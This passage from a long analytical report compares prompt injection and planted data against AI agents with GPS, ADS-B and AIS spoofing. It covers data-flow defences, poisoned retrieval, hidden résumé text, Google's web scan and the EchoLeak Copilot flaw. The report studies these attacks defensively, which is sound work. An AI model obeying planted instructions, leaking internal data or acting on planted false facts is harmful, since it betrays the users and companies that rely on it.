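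Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia that can ask its user to endorse data. If a colleague emails a list of ten jobs for the agent to do, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. Prudentia also has information about which actions its policy will block, so it can look for a plan that avoids them. The table shows the results on AgentDojo with o3-mini, an older OpenAI model.

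| Agent | Tasks completed without any human approval |
|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Basic data-flow tracking | 35.5% |
| FIDES, an earlier Microsoft system that hides untrusted data from the planner | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

Kolluri and colleagues also argue that earlier tests were unfair to data-flow tracking. In those tests, a task counted as failed if the policy blocked an action, but unprotected agents could act without approval. In practice, many agents must ask for approval before doing anything consequential. This objection probably also applies to the fall from 86.5% to 36.5%, since an operator could let the agent ask about a blocked action instead of abandoning the task. Tracking would then take some of the user's time, but most of those tasks would still be possible.

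The tests assumed that people approve honest requests and stop malicious ones, but a user may endorse a false invoice. Its account number then becomes trusted, and the policy no longer stops the payment. One wrong endorsement can do as much harm as ten wrong approvals. The user should therefore endorse an email only after checking the facts that matter, which may take a call to the supplier.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that, when the policy blocks an action, lists the permitted ways to continue, such as getting a manager's approval. The system can also start a temporary copy of the agent to read an untrusted page. The copy may return only values in a form that the main agent fixed in advance, such as a whole number or one option from a list. The system then discards the copy, so the page's text never reaches the main agent.

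Across three models and two benchmarks, the system completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. On the benchmark of business tasks, one model completed 88% with the full system but 35% without the list of ways to recover and continue.

These results call for some caution. The 1,320 runs repeated only 44 task designs. Kravchenko and colleagues also created one of the two benchmarks and wrote the policies for the rival system, FIDES, which did much worse on that benchmark. They acknowledge that the comparison covers only those policies.

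They also acknowledge that a temporary copy can return a false value in a permitted form. Suppose the kettle agent sends a copy to read the reviews and lets it report only whether the kettle is still in production. The false review would lead the copy to answer no, which is a permitted answer. By default the system still treats that answer as untrusted, and the operator must decide whether the main agent may rely on it.

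### Data that an agent saves for later

Data can also lose its label when an agent stores it. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that saves an invoice's details on Monday and is asked to pay it on Tuesday. The attack succeeds on Tuesday if the agent has forgotten that the account number came from an outsider.

SPA stores each value with its label. When a new request arrives, the planner receives a description of the saved data but not the data itself. The planner writes a complete plan, and software checks every data flow in it before the agent uses any tool. If any flow breaks a rule, the whole plan fails and the planner cannot try again.

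This design made the loss of usefulness clear but did not reduce it. On AgentDojo, with a small OpenAI model, the flow checks cut task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. On a version that spread each task over several requests, they cut it from 62.5% to 35.3%. Both drops occurred mainly because legitimate tasks needed to use outside data in actions that required trusted data.

Without the checks, only four of 949 attacks on the ordinary benchmark succeeded, and with them none did. Girrens and Wang say that the attack they used is a weak test of data that causes harm in a later request. The study is therefore better evidence of the drawbacks of strict checks than of how many attacks they prevent.

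Girrens and Wang suggest several ways to recover some of the lost tasks. Each field of a document could have its own label, so that an email's sender address, which the mail service supplies, stays trusted even though the body is not. A tool could also require trusted data only where it matters, so a payment might need a trusted account number but accept an untrusted reference. They have not tested these changes.

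### False sensor readings and fluent explanations

In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) ran an experiment that resembles satellite-navigation spoofing more closely. A control program estimated electricity demand on the German grid and adjusted generation. Its estimate moved part of the way towards each new reading, much as a Kalman filter's does. A language model then explained each action in one sentence for a human operator.

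The researchers added 600 megawatts to the true demand in ten consecutive hourly readings. The program's estimate drifted by up to 490 megawatts, about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a version of Gemini) each explained all ten steps, and none of the 30 explanations mentioned any problem with the readings. The explanations accurately described the program's mistaken estimate and gave sensible reasons for acting on it.

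The test may have been too hard for any detector. The program's estimates were normally off by about 400 megawatts, so an extra 600 did not stand out much. Raval and colleagues did not try larger errors or compare the models with a simple statistical alarm. Their prompt asked for practical implications and told the models not to focus on the mathematics. Each explanation also covered only one step, which made a slow drift hard to see. The result shows that a fluent explanation is no evidence of sound data, but not that language models generally cannot notice false readings.

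The researchers also planted text in the field that named the source of each reading. All three models revealed information from their prompts in response to at least one of these texts. This experiment is the weakest part of the study. Raval and colleagues ran only one trial for each combination of attack and model, their table and chart disagree about some of the results, and all the models are old. Still, the experiment illustrates how text fields in a feed of numbers can carry instructions if software passes them to a language model.

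### Planted documents in search results

Many agents answer questions by searching a collection of documents and adding the closest matches to the model's context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who can add to the collection can plant a document with a false answer. For the attack to work, the document has to match the question well enough for the search to return it, and then lead the model to give the false answer.

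In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues planted false texts in a collection of millions of documents. Five texts for each chosen question produced the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. The model read only the few texts closest to the question, so the attacker needed to control most of those, not most of the collection. Operators therefore can't rely on the size of a collection to protect them from a handful of false pages.

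*RobustRAG*, a defence that Xiang, Wu and colleagues proposed in the same year, has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers. One planted document can then corrupt only one of the answers, whereas if the model read all the documents together, it could affect how the model reads the others.

A simple vote shows what this achieves. Suppose a search returns ten documents, of which seven say that a kettle is still on sale, one says that it isn't and two don't mention it. If an attacker replaces m of the seven correct documents with false ones, the correct answer still wins as long as

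7 − m > 1 + m

The vote therefore withstands two replacements but not three. This holds whatever the planted documents say, so more persuasive wording doesn't help the attacker. But the vote fails if planted documents make up most of the search results, as they could in the *PoisonedRAG* attack. If honest sources repeat a false claim, the vote also counts each copy separately.

Answering from each document separately also doesn't work for questions that need facts from several documents, such as a price from one and a delivery charge from another. The method is best suited to short factual questions with several independent sources.

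Without such a vote, the result depends on how the model weighs documents that disagree. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein found that the models they tested relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored signs that people tend to value, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. An attacker can easily make a planted page relevant by repeating the question before giving the false answer. References and a neutral tone are also easy to fake, so a model that paid more attention to them would not be much safer.

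The operator of a private collection can limit who adds documents and record who added each one. The operator has no such control over the open web, so an agent searching it has to treat whatever it finds as untrusted.

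## Measurements of spoofing and injection in the field

Laboratory tests show what an attack can do, but not how often anyone tries it or how often it works in practice. Researchers can partly answer both questions for satellite navigation, because spoofed aircraft broadcast their false positions and anyone can record them. Researchers have also counted planted text on web pages and in résumés, but they can seldom see how an AI agent responded to it, because agents don't broadcast what they do.

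### How spoofed aircraft show up in public data

Most aircraft broadcast ADS-B positions based on GPS alone, without inertial sensor data (Felux, Lenders and colleagues, 2025, *Navigating Turbulence*). An airliner can therefore broadcast a false position while its navigation system rejects the GPS data and keeps it on course. The OpenSky Network, which has more than 7,000 registered receivers, stores these broadcasts, and researchers search them for signs of spoofing.

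The most obvious sign of spoofing is a sudden jump in an aircraft's reported position. An aircraft flying over Poland, for example, may report a position in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory to the north, and jump back when it leaves the affected area. The reported speed can also reveal spoofing. *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025*, a Stanford University study by Lo, Liu and colleagues, notes that airliners cruise at about 500 knots (930 km/h) and slow to about 200 knots (370 km/h) only to land. A slower aircraft far from any airport is suspicious, although it could be a helicopter. Another sign is a cluster of aircraft that all report roughly the same position at the same time.

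Altitude provides another check, because an aircraft's altimeter measures air pressure, which a false radio signal can't change. ADS-B reports include the difference between this altitude and the GPS altitude. The difference normally changes gradually, so a sudden change suggests the GPS altitude is false. Lo and colleagues believed that no public map yet used this test, though Felux and colleagues include inconsistent altitudes among the anomalies they look for.

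Like EASA, Felux and colleagues use integrity values to find jamming. Every hour, they compare how many flights in an area report low values (below 4) with how many report high ones (above 6).

### Using one unsigned channel to check another

These maps use ADS-B messages, which are unauthenticated and easy to forge, as evidence about GPS signals, which are also unauthenticated. This is reasonable because someone who spoofs GPS doesn't normally control the aircraft's transponders, which keep reporting whatever position the GPS receiver computes. The pattern would also be hard to fake, because a forger would have to imitate many aircraft from different airlines, match each one's real track before and after the false section, and reach ADS-B receivers that belong to many different people.

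Other measurements support the maps. Lo and colleagues used multilateration to follow a business jet near Kaliningrad while its own reports were missing or false. Their ground receiver in the Polish port of Gdynia picked up jamming on two GPS frequencies but no spoofing. In *Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit*, Clements, Ellis and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a way to locate a spoofer on the ground during a single pass of one satellite. Their method uses the spoofer's signal, so forged ADS-B messages can't affect the result.

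Faulty transponders, forged messages and dishonest volunteers could all corrupt the maps. Felux and colleagues acknowledge that they can't eliminate false positives, but they reduce them by adjusting thresholds and examining longer periods. Nobody seems to have much reason to fake interference now, but that could change if authorities began closing airspace based on the maps.

Estimating the spoofer's location requires more assumptions. For Kaliningrad, Felux and colleagues took 284 positions that aircraft at similar altitudes had reported just before the false ones began, and fitted a circle to them. The circle was centred in Kaliningrad and had a radius of 220 km. This method assumes a single spoofer that reaches equally far in every direction. Lo and colleagues found that some of the false signals affected aircraft mainly on one side, and that several antennas might be involved, so the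 circle's centre is only a rough estimate of the spoofer's location.

### What Stanford found in each region

The table summarises Lo and colleagues' findings for three regions. The last column shows what they inferred from the size and speed of the false tracks.

| Region | When spoofing began | False tracks | Speed | Likely targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | By 2018, with rapid growth from 2023 | Circles, part-circles, straight lines and 11-sided polygons, 2–11 km across | About 200 km/h or 200 knots at Smolensk | Cruise missiles and fixed-wing drones |
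| Myanmar | About August 2024 | Circles 60–400 m across | About 70 km/h for the largest | Small commercial drones |
| India–Pakistan border | About the end of May 2024 | Circles about 300–380 m across | About 110 km/h | Small military drones |

Lo and colleagues give the Smolensk speed as about 200 knots (370 km/h) in one place and 200 km/h in another. The lower figure is more likely because they compare it with the 185 km/h cruising speed of the Shahed-136 drone, and because it fits the range of 70 to 200 km/h that Romano and colleagues gave for some observed tracks. Either speed is far too slow for an airliner at cruising altitude.

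In Myanmar, the smallest circle was about as wide as a large airliner's wingspan, so no airliner could have flown it. One of the false signals there affected 37 aircraft over 24 hours. Spoofing continued after the earthquake of March 2025, even though international rescue teams needed satellite navigation.

Around Kaliningrad, occasional jamming began in 2022 or 2023, and regular spoofing began in November 2024. Felux and colleagues found more than 3,000 flights that had reported false positions there, including 150 on 30 December 2024. Lo and colleagues also found regular spoofing in Georgia, Azerbaijan, Iraq, Iran, Israel, the eastern Mediterranean and the Persian Gulf.

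The maps can't show spoofing where no aircraft are flying. On the India–Pakistan border, detections stopped for a time in late April and early May 2025, during fighting between the two countries. Lo and colleagues think airlines were probably avoiding the area, so there were no reports to analyse. Coverage is also poor over oceans, in much of Africa and in most of Russia, where few people run receivers.

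### Detections, recorded losses and incident reports

Felux and colleagues detected spoofing on 1,000 to 1,500 flights a day from about May 2024, and on fewer than 500 a day from about September. They attribute the fall mainly to less spoofing in the Middle East and around the Black Sea, where air traffic is heavy. One spoofer in the Middle East that had been active almost all day began to operate for shorter periods. The number of affected flights therefore depends on the traffic near each spoofer as well as the number of spoofers.

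EASA publishes a current list of affected flight information regions, the blocks into which authorities divide airspace. On 25 November 2026, it listed 43 regions for the previous seven days and 49 for the previous 30 days, with Ankara first in both periods. EASA ranks the regions by integrity values, so a high rank mainly indicates jamming rather than spoofing.

*Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), published by the airlines' trade association, IATA, reports that the rate of GPS signal loss rose from 39.9 per 1,000 flights in 2023 to 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. Aircraft recorded these losses automatically. Jamming is the most likely cause of most of them, but solar storms and other conditions can also interrupt the signal. At the time of the assessment, IATA was still developing a way to identify spoofing in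 this data.

The other set comes from incident reports. IATA (2026) found that reports of jamming rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025, while reports of GPS spoofing rose by 193%. Spoofing reports may have risen partly because crews got better at recognising spoofing or more willing to report it. The automatic record of signal losses doesn't depend on crews recognising or reporting anything, but it can't confirm the rise in spoofing.

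Incident reports greatly understate the number of affected flights. According to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, recorded 36,253 interference events in the 21 months to September 2024, or about 1,700 a month. The article also cites a separate working group's estimate that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month, or about 1,300 a day. That daily rate is in line with Felux and colleagues' count, though the two may draw on the same ADS-B data.

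A Honeywell executive quoted in Aviation Week's *Spoofing* says that EASA reported 6,000 spoofing events for 2024 and that the true number is believed to be 50 times higher. That would be 300,000 a year, or about 820 a day. Honeywell sells equipment to counter spoofing, so it has an interest in a high figure, but this one is close to the number estimated from the aircraft's own broadcasts.

Reporting rules can also distort trends. EASA guidance lets airlines stop reporting jamming that had no effect on safety, because ADS-B data covers jamming more completely, but asks them to report all spoofing. Jamming reports could therefore fall even if jamming didn't. Latvia's air navigation service recorded 848 GPS disturbances in the first ten months of 2026, down 27.7% from a year earlier (Nozare.lv, *GPS traucējumu skaits Latvijas gaisa telpā desmit mēnešos samazinājies par 27,7%*, 2026). That drop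 may reflect less interference, a change in reporting, or both.

### Bystanders and targets

Most of the airliners on these maps were probably bystanders. The false tracks move at the speeds of drones, and every aircraft within range receives the same ones. Many of the spoofers are near battlefields or places a government wants to protect. The research organisation C4ADS (2019) found that spoofing in Russia closely followed the movements of the head of state. Felux and colleagues detected spoofing around Macau on the day China's president arrived there in December 2024.

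Not everyone thinks the disruption is accidental. Todd Humphreys, quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025), accepts that much Russian interference is tied to the war in Ukraine, but he considers interference originating far from the front, for example in Kaliningrad, more likely to be offensive. Offensive interference need not target a particular aircraft, since someone who wants to disrupt a region's air traffic can send the same false signal to every aircraft there.

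Felux and colleagues acknowledge that their maps also can't reveal an attack on a single aircraft, because they remove errors by keeping only false locations that several aircraft report. An attacker who slowly steered one aircraft off course would produce neither a cluster nor a jump. The maps are therefore good evidence that untargeted spoofing is common, but not that targeted spoofing is rare.

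Felux and colleagues report that most passenger aircraft have been effective at detecting spoofing and rejecting the GPS data, and that large deviations from the planned route have been very rare. But the spoofing signals probably weren't meant for these aircraft, and they often moved the reported position a long way at once. An adaptive attacker would try to avoid such an obvious error, so these results don't show how well the same defences would work against one.

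### Planted instructions on the public web

The closest equivalent for AI agents is a web scan that Google published in 2026. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for text meant to instruct AI systems. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the archive adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month, and the scan focused on static sites such as blogs and forums, including comment sections. Google left social media for a later study.

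According to SecurityWeek, the researchers first searched for known injection patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives. Google reports an overwhelming number of false positives, many of them in research papers and articles about prompt injection, which is another example of the base-rate problem.

The remaining cases included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search-engine promotion, helpful guidance for agents and some malicious attacks. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as finding a 32% increase in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. This doesn't show how common the attacks were, because a rise from 100 pages to 132 and a rise from 100,000 to 132,000 are both 32% increases.

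Google's researchers thought few of the attacks would work. One page contained instructions for agents to delete all files on the user's computer, but the researchers considered it unlikely to succeed. They mostly found individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. They also saw few advanced attacks and inferred that attackers had not yet begun to use published research on a large scale, according to a passage quoted in a 2026 repost on Shamelessly Plugged.

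That conclusion is plausible for the text the scan could find. But a search for known patterns can miss new wording, which is what an adaptive attacker would use. It also misses planted data, such as a false review of a kettle, because that data contains no instructions. The archive also would not include an email sent to one company's payment agent. Like the maps of aircraft, the scan covers indiscriminate attacks much better than targeted ones.

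Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, also studied how common injections are on the web, which techniques they use and what they are for. They point out that site owners and contributors can plant instructions, as can outside attackers, so an injection on a page doesn't necessarily mean that somebody broke into the site.

### Hidden text in résumés

Résumés provide a more focused measurement because the person who plants text in one usually wants a particular outcome from one employer. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) examined real PDF résumés for text that is hard for a person to see, such as white letters on a white background. *ResumeShield* (2026) describes a production study, apparently the same one, of about 200,000 résumés. About 1% of them contained hidden injections, a higher share than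 in the preceding period.

Many of these injections may have been planted data rather than instructions. Four of six examples in the May 2026 study hid such data: a long list of skills and business keywords, a description of experience as a senior data engineer, the requirements copied from the job advertisement, and a professional certificate. These examples don't show how common each method was, because the researchers chose them to illustrate different methods.

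*ResumeShield* reports that invented qualifications can work more reliably than instructions because many screening systems first sort a résumé's contents into fields. An instruction to the model may not fit any field, but a hidden certificate can be listed as a qualification. This is the kind of data injection that Choi and colleagues tested, and applicants have an obvious reason to try it.

Controlled tests give some idea of whether hidden text changes hiring decisions, which counting it can't show. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, a 2026 study, compared descriptive text with direct instructions when only one résumé in the pool contained an injection. The table gives the success rates.

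| Model and candidate | Descriptive text | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, all candidates equally good | 86.2% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, strong candidate in a mixed pool | 59.2% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, weak candidate in a mixed pool | 41.0% | 93.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, all candidates equally good | 7.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, strong candidate in a mixed pool | 13.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, weak candidate in a mixed pool | 6.8% | 45.6% |

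Instructions worked better than descriptive text in five of the six comparisons, which seems to contradict *ResumeShield*. The results most likely differ because the screening systems differ. A model that reads the whole résumé can follow an instruction in it, while a system that extracts fields first may discard the instruction and keep the false qualification. Descriptive text may also be less persuasive than a specific invented qualification.

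If all 2,000 or so hidden injections had faced one of these conditions, anywhere from about 140 to about 1,860 could have succeeded, a range too wide to be a useful estimate. The actual screening systems may have used other models, and a recruiter may have noticed a false claim later. *ResumeShield* also cites experiments in which self-promotional injections helped when they were rare, as they still are at 1% of résumés, but stopped working once many candidates used them.

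### What the two kinds of measurement can observe

The measurements differ in what they cover and in whether they can show that an attack worked.

| | ADS-B maps | Google's web scan | Résumé study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Flights within range of participating receivers | Static public web pages | About 200,000 résumés |
| Attacks likely to be missed | Attacks on one aircraft, slow drifts, spoofing where nobody flies | New wording, false facts, private messages | Invented qualifications in ordinary visible text |
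| Evidence of success | The receiver reported a false position | None from the page itself | None from the résumé itself |

Each aircraft on a spoofing map had a receiver that accepted a false signal. The data can also show lasting effects. Of 397 transatlantic flights that encountered spoofing over the Black Sea in summer 2024, 10% were still broadcasting severely reduced navigation performance when they reached oceanic airspace. The maps don't always show whether an aircraft's other systems also used the false position, but researchers can sometimes infer this from its true track.

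A planted instruction on a web page is only evidence of an attempt. Whether any agent read or obeyed it could be found only in the records of the companies and users who run the agents, which researchers can't normally see. Comparing the 1% figure for résumés with the share of flights that report spoofing would therefore be misleading, because the résumé figure counts attempts and the flight figure counts receivers that accepted false data.

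Under-reporting is also harder to estimate for agents than for aircraft. Aviation researchers can compare incident reports with automatic detections, which show that most affected flights never appear in the reports. The web scan and the résumé study have no second count to compare with. A company might not realise that its agent had relied on a false fact, and so might never report it.

Aviation authorities plan to improve their own measurements. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) calls for minimum requirements for interference monitoring tools. It also describes work on ADS-B messages in which GNSS receivers would report interference directly, so researchers wouldn't have to infer it from strange positions. Monitoring still needs someone to maintain it, and Stanford GPS Lab is looking for an organisation to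 run the software for *GNSS Interference Detection using ADS-B*, its website for one of the main public maps, in the long term.

An equivalent for agents would record what the agent read, the source of that information and what the agent then did. This is an inference from the aviation work. If operators shared such records with private details removed, researchers could begin to measure how many attacks succeed as well as how many people attempt them. The records would still miss false information that nobody detected.

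## Incidents, and the procedures that followed

Maps and surveys can show how common false data is, but individual incidents better show how it leads to a wrong action and what stops it. In one recent case, an automatic system ordered airliners near Washington to descend to avoid an aircraft that wasn't there.

### False collision alerts near Washington

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) as a last protection against mid-air collisions. It queries nearby transponders and works out each aircraft's range and altitude from the replies. Pilots train to obey its climb and descend orders immediately, according to the NTSB (2026), the US accident investigator. TCAS doesn't need ground equipment, so it can still work when air traffic control fails. But it accepts replies without proof of who sent them, including replies from older transponders that give altitude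 but no identity.

On 1 March 2025, the crews of eight aircraft approaching Reagan National Airport reported TCAS orders within about three hours. Longo, Ratto and colleagues (2026) established this in *Unknown Target* from radio recordings and the aircraft's own broadcasts. One crew told controllers that "there was something diving straight onto us", according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. Three of the eight aircraft broke off their landings.

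The pilots saw no other aircraft, although visibility was good, and controllers had nothing on radar. Hoag and Sirigu of Aireon, which tracks aircraft by satellite, report in *DCA TCAS Anomalies Explained* that the alerts always placed the supposed intruder at 2,300 feet, whatever the altitude of the aircraft receiving them. Longo and colleagues found that altitude in 106 of 110 alert messages and attributed the other four to transmission errors. The affected aircraft came from two manufacturers and were built over a 17-year span, so a shared equipment fault was very unlikely.

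The FAA traced the alerts to a Secret Service system for countering drones. FAA officials identified the system by analysing radio signals, according to a letter from the senior Democrats on two House committees (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The FAA said the Secret Service had operated the system outside the agreed limits and without notifying the FAA. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, blamed tests by the Secret Service and the Navy, as Funk (2025) reports in *Secret Service anti-drone test accidentally sent D.C. flights urgent cockpit alerts*.

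The Secret Service denied testing any drone system in the region that day. Its denial doesn't address whether it used one against a suspected drone, a possibility the House letter also raised. *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights in 2025* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the FAA later said it had pinpointed and corrected the source. The evidence for a transmitter on the ground is therefore strong. The evidence that it belonged to the Secret Service is fairly strong, but the agency disputes part of the account and the FAA's analysis isn't public.

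It is also unclear whether anyone meant to create a false aircraft, because the recorded alerts can't show intent. Longo and colleagues call the events consistent with a deliberate cyberattack, because the data are a good fit for a ground transmitter imitating an aircraft. They also suggest that a counter-drone system could do this on purpose, to keep aircraft out of protected airspace. Cruz described something more like an accident, in which the equipment used a frequency too close to that of TCAS.

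The pilots were right to obey, even though the orders were false, because a real collision alert leaves no time to check a second source. Few of an AI agent's tasks are that urgent. A payment can usually wait while someone checks the account number, so an agent has less excuse for acting on a single unverified message.

The FAA took days to find the transmitter, according to Shepardson's source. Longo and colleagues propose locating such a transmitter using the alert messages that affected aircraft already broadcast. On the Washington data, their method narrowed the search to about 4.3 square kilometres after two encounters, less than an hour into the incident. It assumes a single, stationary transmitter.

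### The tanker that broadcast two kinds of false position

Ships broadcast their positions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which resembles ADS-B. American authorities accused the tanker Skipper of falsifying its position when the US Coast Guard boarded it on 10 December 2025. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* identifies three periods that year when the ship's track was false, with different causes.

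The first episode, on 5 July, lasted 33 minutes. Outside interference with satellite navigation made the ship's reported position circle an oil terminal in Iran. The ship was probably broadcasting the position its receiver computed, as an airliner with a spoofed receiver would.

A few hours later, the reported track no longer looked like a real tanker's movement. A European radar satellite passed over early on 6 July and detected no ship at the broadcast position, though the Skipper is 333 metres long and should have been easy to see. TankerTrackers.com, which follows oil shipments, placed it at another Iranian terminal on 8 July.

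From 27 October to 8 December, the Skipper's broadcasts showed it drifting off Guyana. That is believable behaviour for a waiting tanker, and a check against a speed limit would not have flagged it. But *The New York Times* published an image of the ship at a Venezuelan oil terminal on 18 November.

The satellite images are good evidence that the broadcasts were false. SkyTruth says the ship's operators likely falsified them deliberately, and the long periods of false data in convenient places support that view. A digital signature would not have helped, since the operators could have signed the false reports with the ship's own key. The images exposed the false reports because the operators had no control over the images. An agent dealing with a dishonest supplier has the same problem, because a properly signed invoice can charge for goods the supplier never sent.

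### False aircraft on a tracking website

In January 2026, an aircraft with the callsign VANCE1 appeared to draw shapes over the United States on ADS-B Exchange, a website that combines data from volunteers' receivers. *A fake Air Force One seemed to appear over the United States* (Fan, 2026) attributes the track to someone feeding the website false data. A commenter on wubin's post *Somebody used spoofed ADSB signals to raster the meme of JD Vance* noted that other tracking sites didn't show the aircraft, which suggests that someone sent the data to one website over the internet rather than broadcasting it by radio. No official finding appears to confirm this, and who did it is unknown.

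A hobbyist in the website's forum thread *Bogus tracks GL7T D-AGLO 3C5D8F* thought that one receiver had supplied similar false data about US government aircraft. The same person also described a false business jet that repeatedly followed the routes of real airline flights. Four to six receivers, sometimes more, seemed to confirm it, but when it supposedly took off from Munich, live video of the runway showed no such jet.

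The business jet remains unexplained, and one forum post is weak evidence. If the account is right, a single camera revealed an error that counting receivers would have missed. A false track copied from a real flight would also pass most plausibility rules.

### A flaw in an AI assistant and a camera's false signature

The best-known agent case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. Copilot is an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email to answer a question from the employee, it could follow the instructions and send internal data to the outsider. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had not affected any customers. EchoLeak is firm evidence that such an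 attack could work on a widely used product, but nobody is known to have exploited the flaw before researchers found it.

Nikon's Z6III camera could add Content Credentials to photographs, but in 2025 a user found a way to make it sign an image from another camera. The signature was valid, but the camera should not have signed that image. Nikon suspended the service and revoked its certificates. The revocation also affected photographers who had used the feature honestly.

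### Terrain warnings at 37,000 feet

Spoofed satellite navigation can also trigger false instructions to pilots. A Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS) compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground and warns of high terrain ahead. If spoofing makes the aircraft appear to be near a mountain, TAWS may issue a warning to pull up.

*Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control organisations, gives a year of reports from one region of airspace near a conflict zone. Controllers filed the reports in 2024 based on what crews told them, and the report categories overlap.

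| Event | Reports |
|---|---|
| All satellite navigation interference | 2,653 |
| Interference classified as spoofing | 799 |
| Crew needed directions from a radar controller | 513 |
| Aircraft left its cleared route | 41 |
| Terrain warning sounded | 32 |
| Collision avoidance system had problems | 24 |
| Aircraft left its cleared altitude | 9 |

All nine altitude deviations were sudden climbs without a controller's permission. In June 2024, an aircraft at 37,000 feet responded to a terrain warning by climbing towards another aircraft flying the opposite way at 38,000 feet. Controllers noticed the climb and told the crew about the other aircraft. The climb reached 37,400 feet before the crew descended, reducing the vertical separation to about 600 feet instead of the required 1,000.

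No mountain on Earth is much higher than 29,000 feet, so the aircraft's pressure altimeter reading was enough to show that the warning was false. A fixed rule could have suppressed the warning, although CANSO doesn't propose one.

In April 2024, an aircraft was coming in to land in good weather when a false terrain warning sounded. The published procedure for a missed landing there was to climb to 2,000 feet, but the crew climbed to about 6,500. No other aircraft happened to be above them. CANSO considers fast, unexpected climbs the most serious effect on air traffic control, because controllers often don't know where the aircraft will stop climbing.

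A false terrain warning can also silence a real alert about another aircraft. Terrain warnings take priority over these alerts because hitting the ground is normally the more immediate danger. Someone who spoofs satellite signals can therefore interfere with a working collision avoidance system without sending it any false data.

### How false warnings wear down trust

After several false terrain warnings, pilots may start to ignore them, and CANSO warns that they could then disregard a real one. It also warns that a steady stream of cockpit alerts can hide faults unrelated to spoofing, and describes how crews and airlines gradually get used to a risk because nothing bad has happened yet. RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* quotes a similar list from an FAA guide, including mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts.

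This happened in the simulator study, where some pilots switched the terrain warning off. Their response is understandable, but ignoring a real warning is far more dangerous than obeying a false one. If 99 of every 100 warnings in a region are false, a pilot who ignores them all will be right 99 times but may hit a mountain the one time the warning is real.

Pilots' mistrust of their instruments is partly justified, so telling them to trust the instruments more won't solve this. A better remedy is to separate the functions that depend on satellite positions from those that don't. CANSO notes that the basic functions of TAWS detect terrain directly below the aircraft and don't need the position that the look-ahead function uses. A crew that could switch off only the look-ahead function would keep some protection.

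The same approach would suit an agent's warnings, though this is an inference. If a filter raises many false alarms on web pages, the operator could turn it off but keep the rule that blocks payments to new accounts.

### What crews and controllers do now

Crews often have to recognise spoofing themselves. According to CANSO, current aircraft systems don't detect it automatically or give a specific alert for it. AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* lists signs from the FAA's guide that pilots should look for, such as a shifting clock, conflicting position sources, odd behaviour on the moving map and false terrain warnings. Franklin (2026), of EASA, adds in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* that crews may not know at first whether the fault is in their own aircraft or affects everyone nearby.

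Under the guidance, pilots should compare satellite navigation with other sources and, if necessary, stop relying on it. They can then navigate by ground beacons, land using ground-based systems or ask a controller for directions. Controllers stop relying on ADS-B positions from affected aircraft and use radar where they have it. They also watch for aircraft leaving their cleared routes, and may have to double the vertical separation to 2,000 feet if interference has affected an aircraft's ability to fly at closely spaced altitudes.

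CANSO recommends keeping enough beacons and landing systems to support this, even though satellite navigation has made many of them seem unnecessary. It also recommends regular training, because controllers may have to use procedures they haven't practised for years.

Some fallbacks, often including multilateration, depend on satellites for their time. In August 2024, every aircraft on one sector's radar screen jumped back to an earlier position for about five seconds, and two disappeared at the edge of the region. Engineers found that interference had affected three of the five radars, which took their time from satellites. They disconnected the radars' satellite antennas and switched to internal clocks, set from a time source on the ground. CANSO reports that this has worked so far.

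Each side also has to know which source the other has stopped using. Before Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 crashed in December 2024, its crew told a controller at Grozny that they had lost both GPS receivers and wanted to land using a radio beacon. The controller asked whether they wanted a satellite approach. They said no and repeated that they had lost GPS, but the controller still told them to expect a satellite approach.

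A missile then struck the aircraft as it left the area. It crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people, and 29 survived. CANSO attributes the loss of flight controls to the missile, so spoofing did not cause the crash. But the exchange shows how hard it can be to exclude a source when other people's procedures still rely on it.

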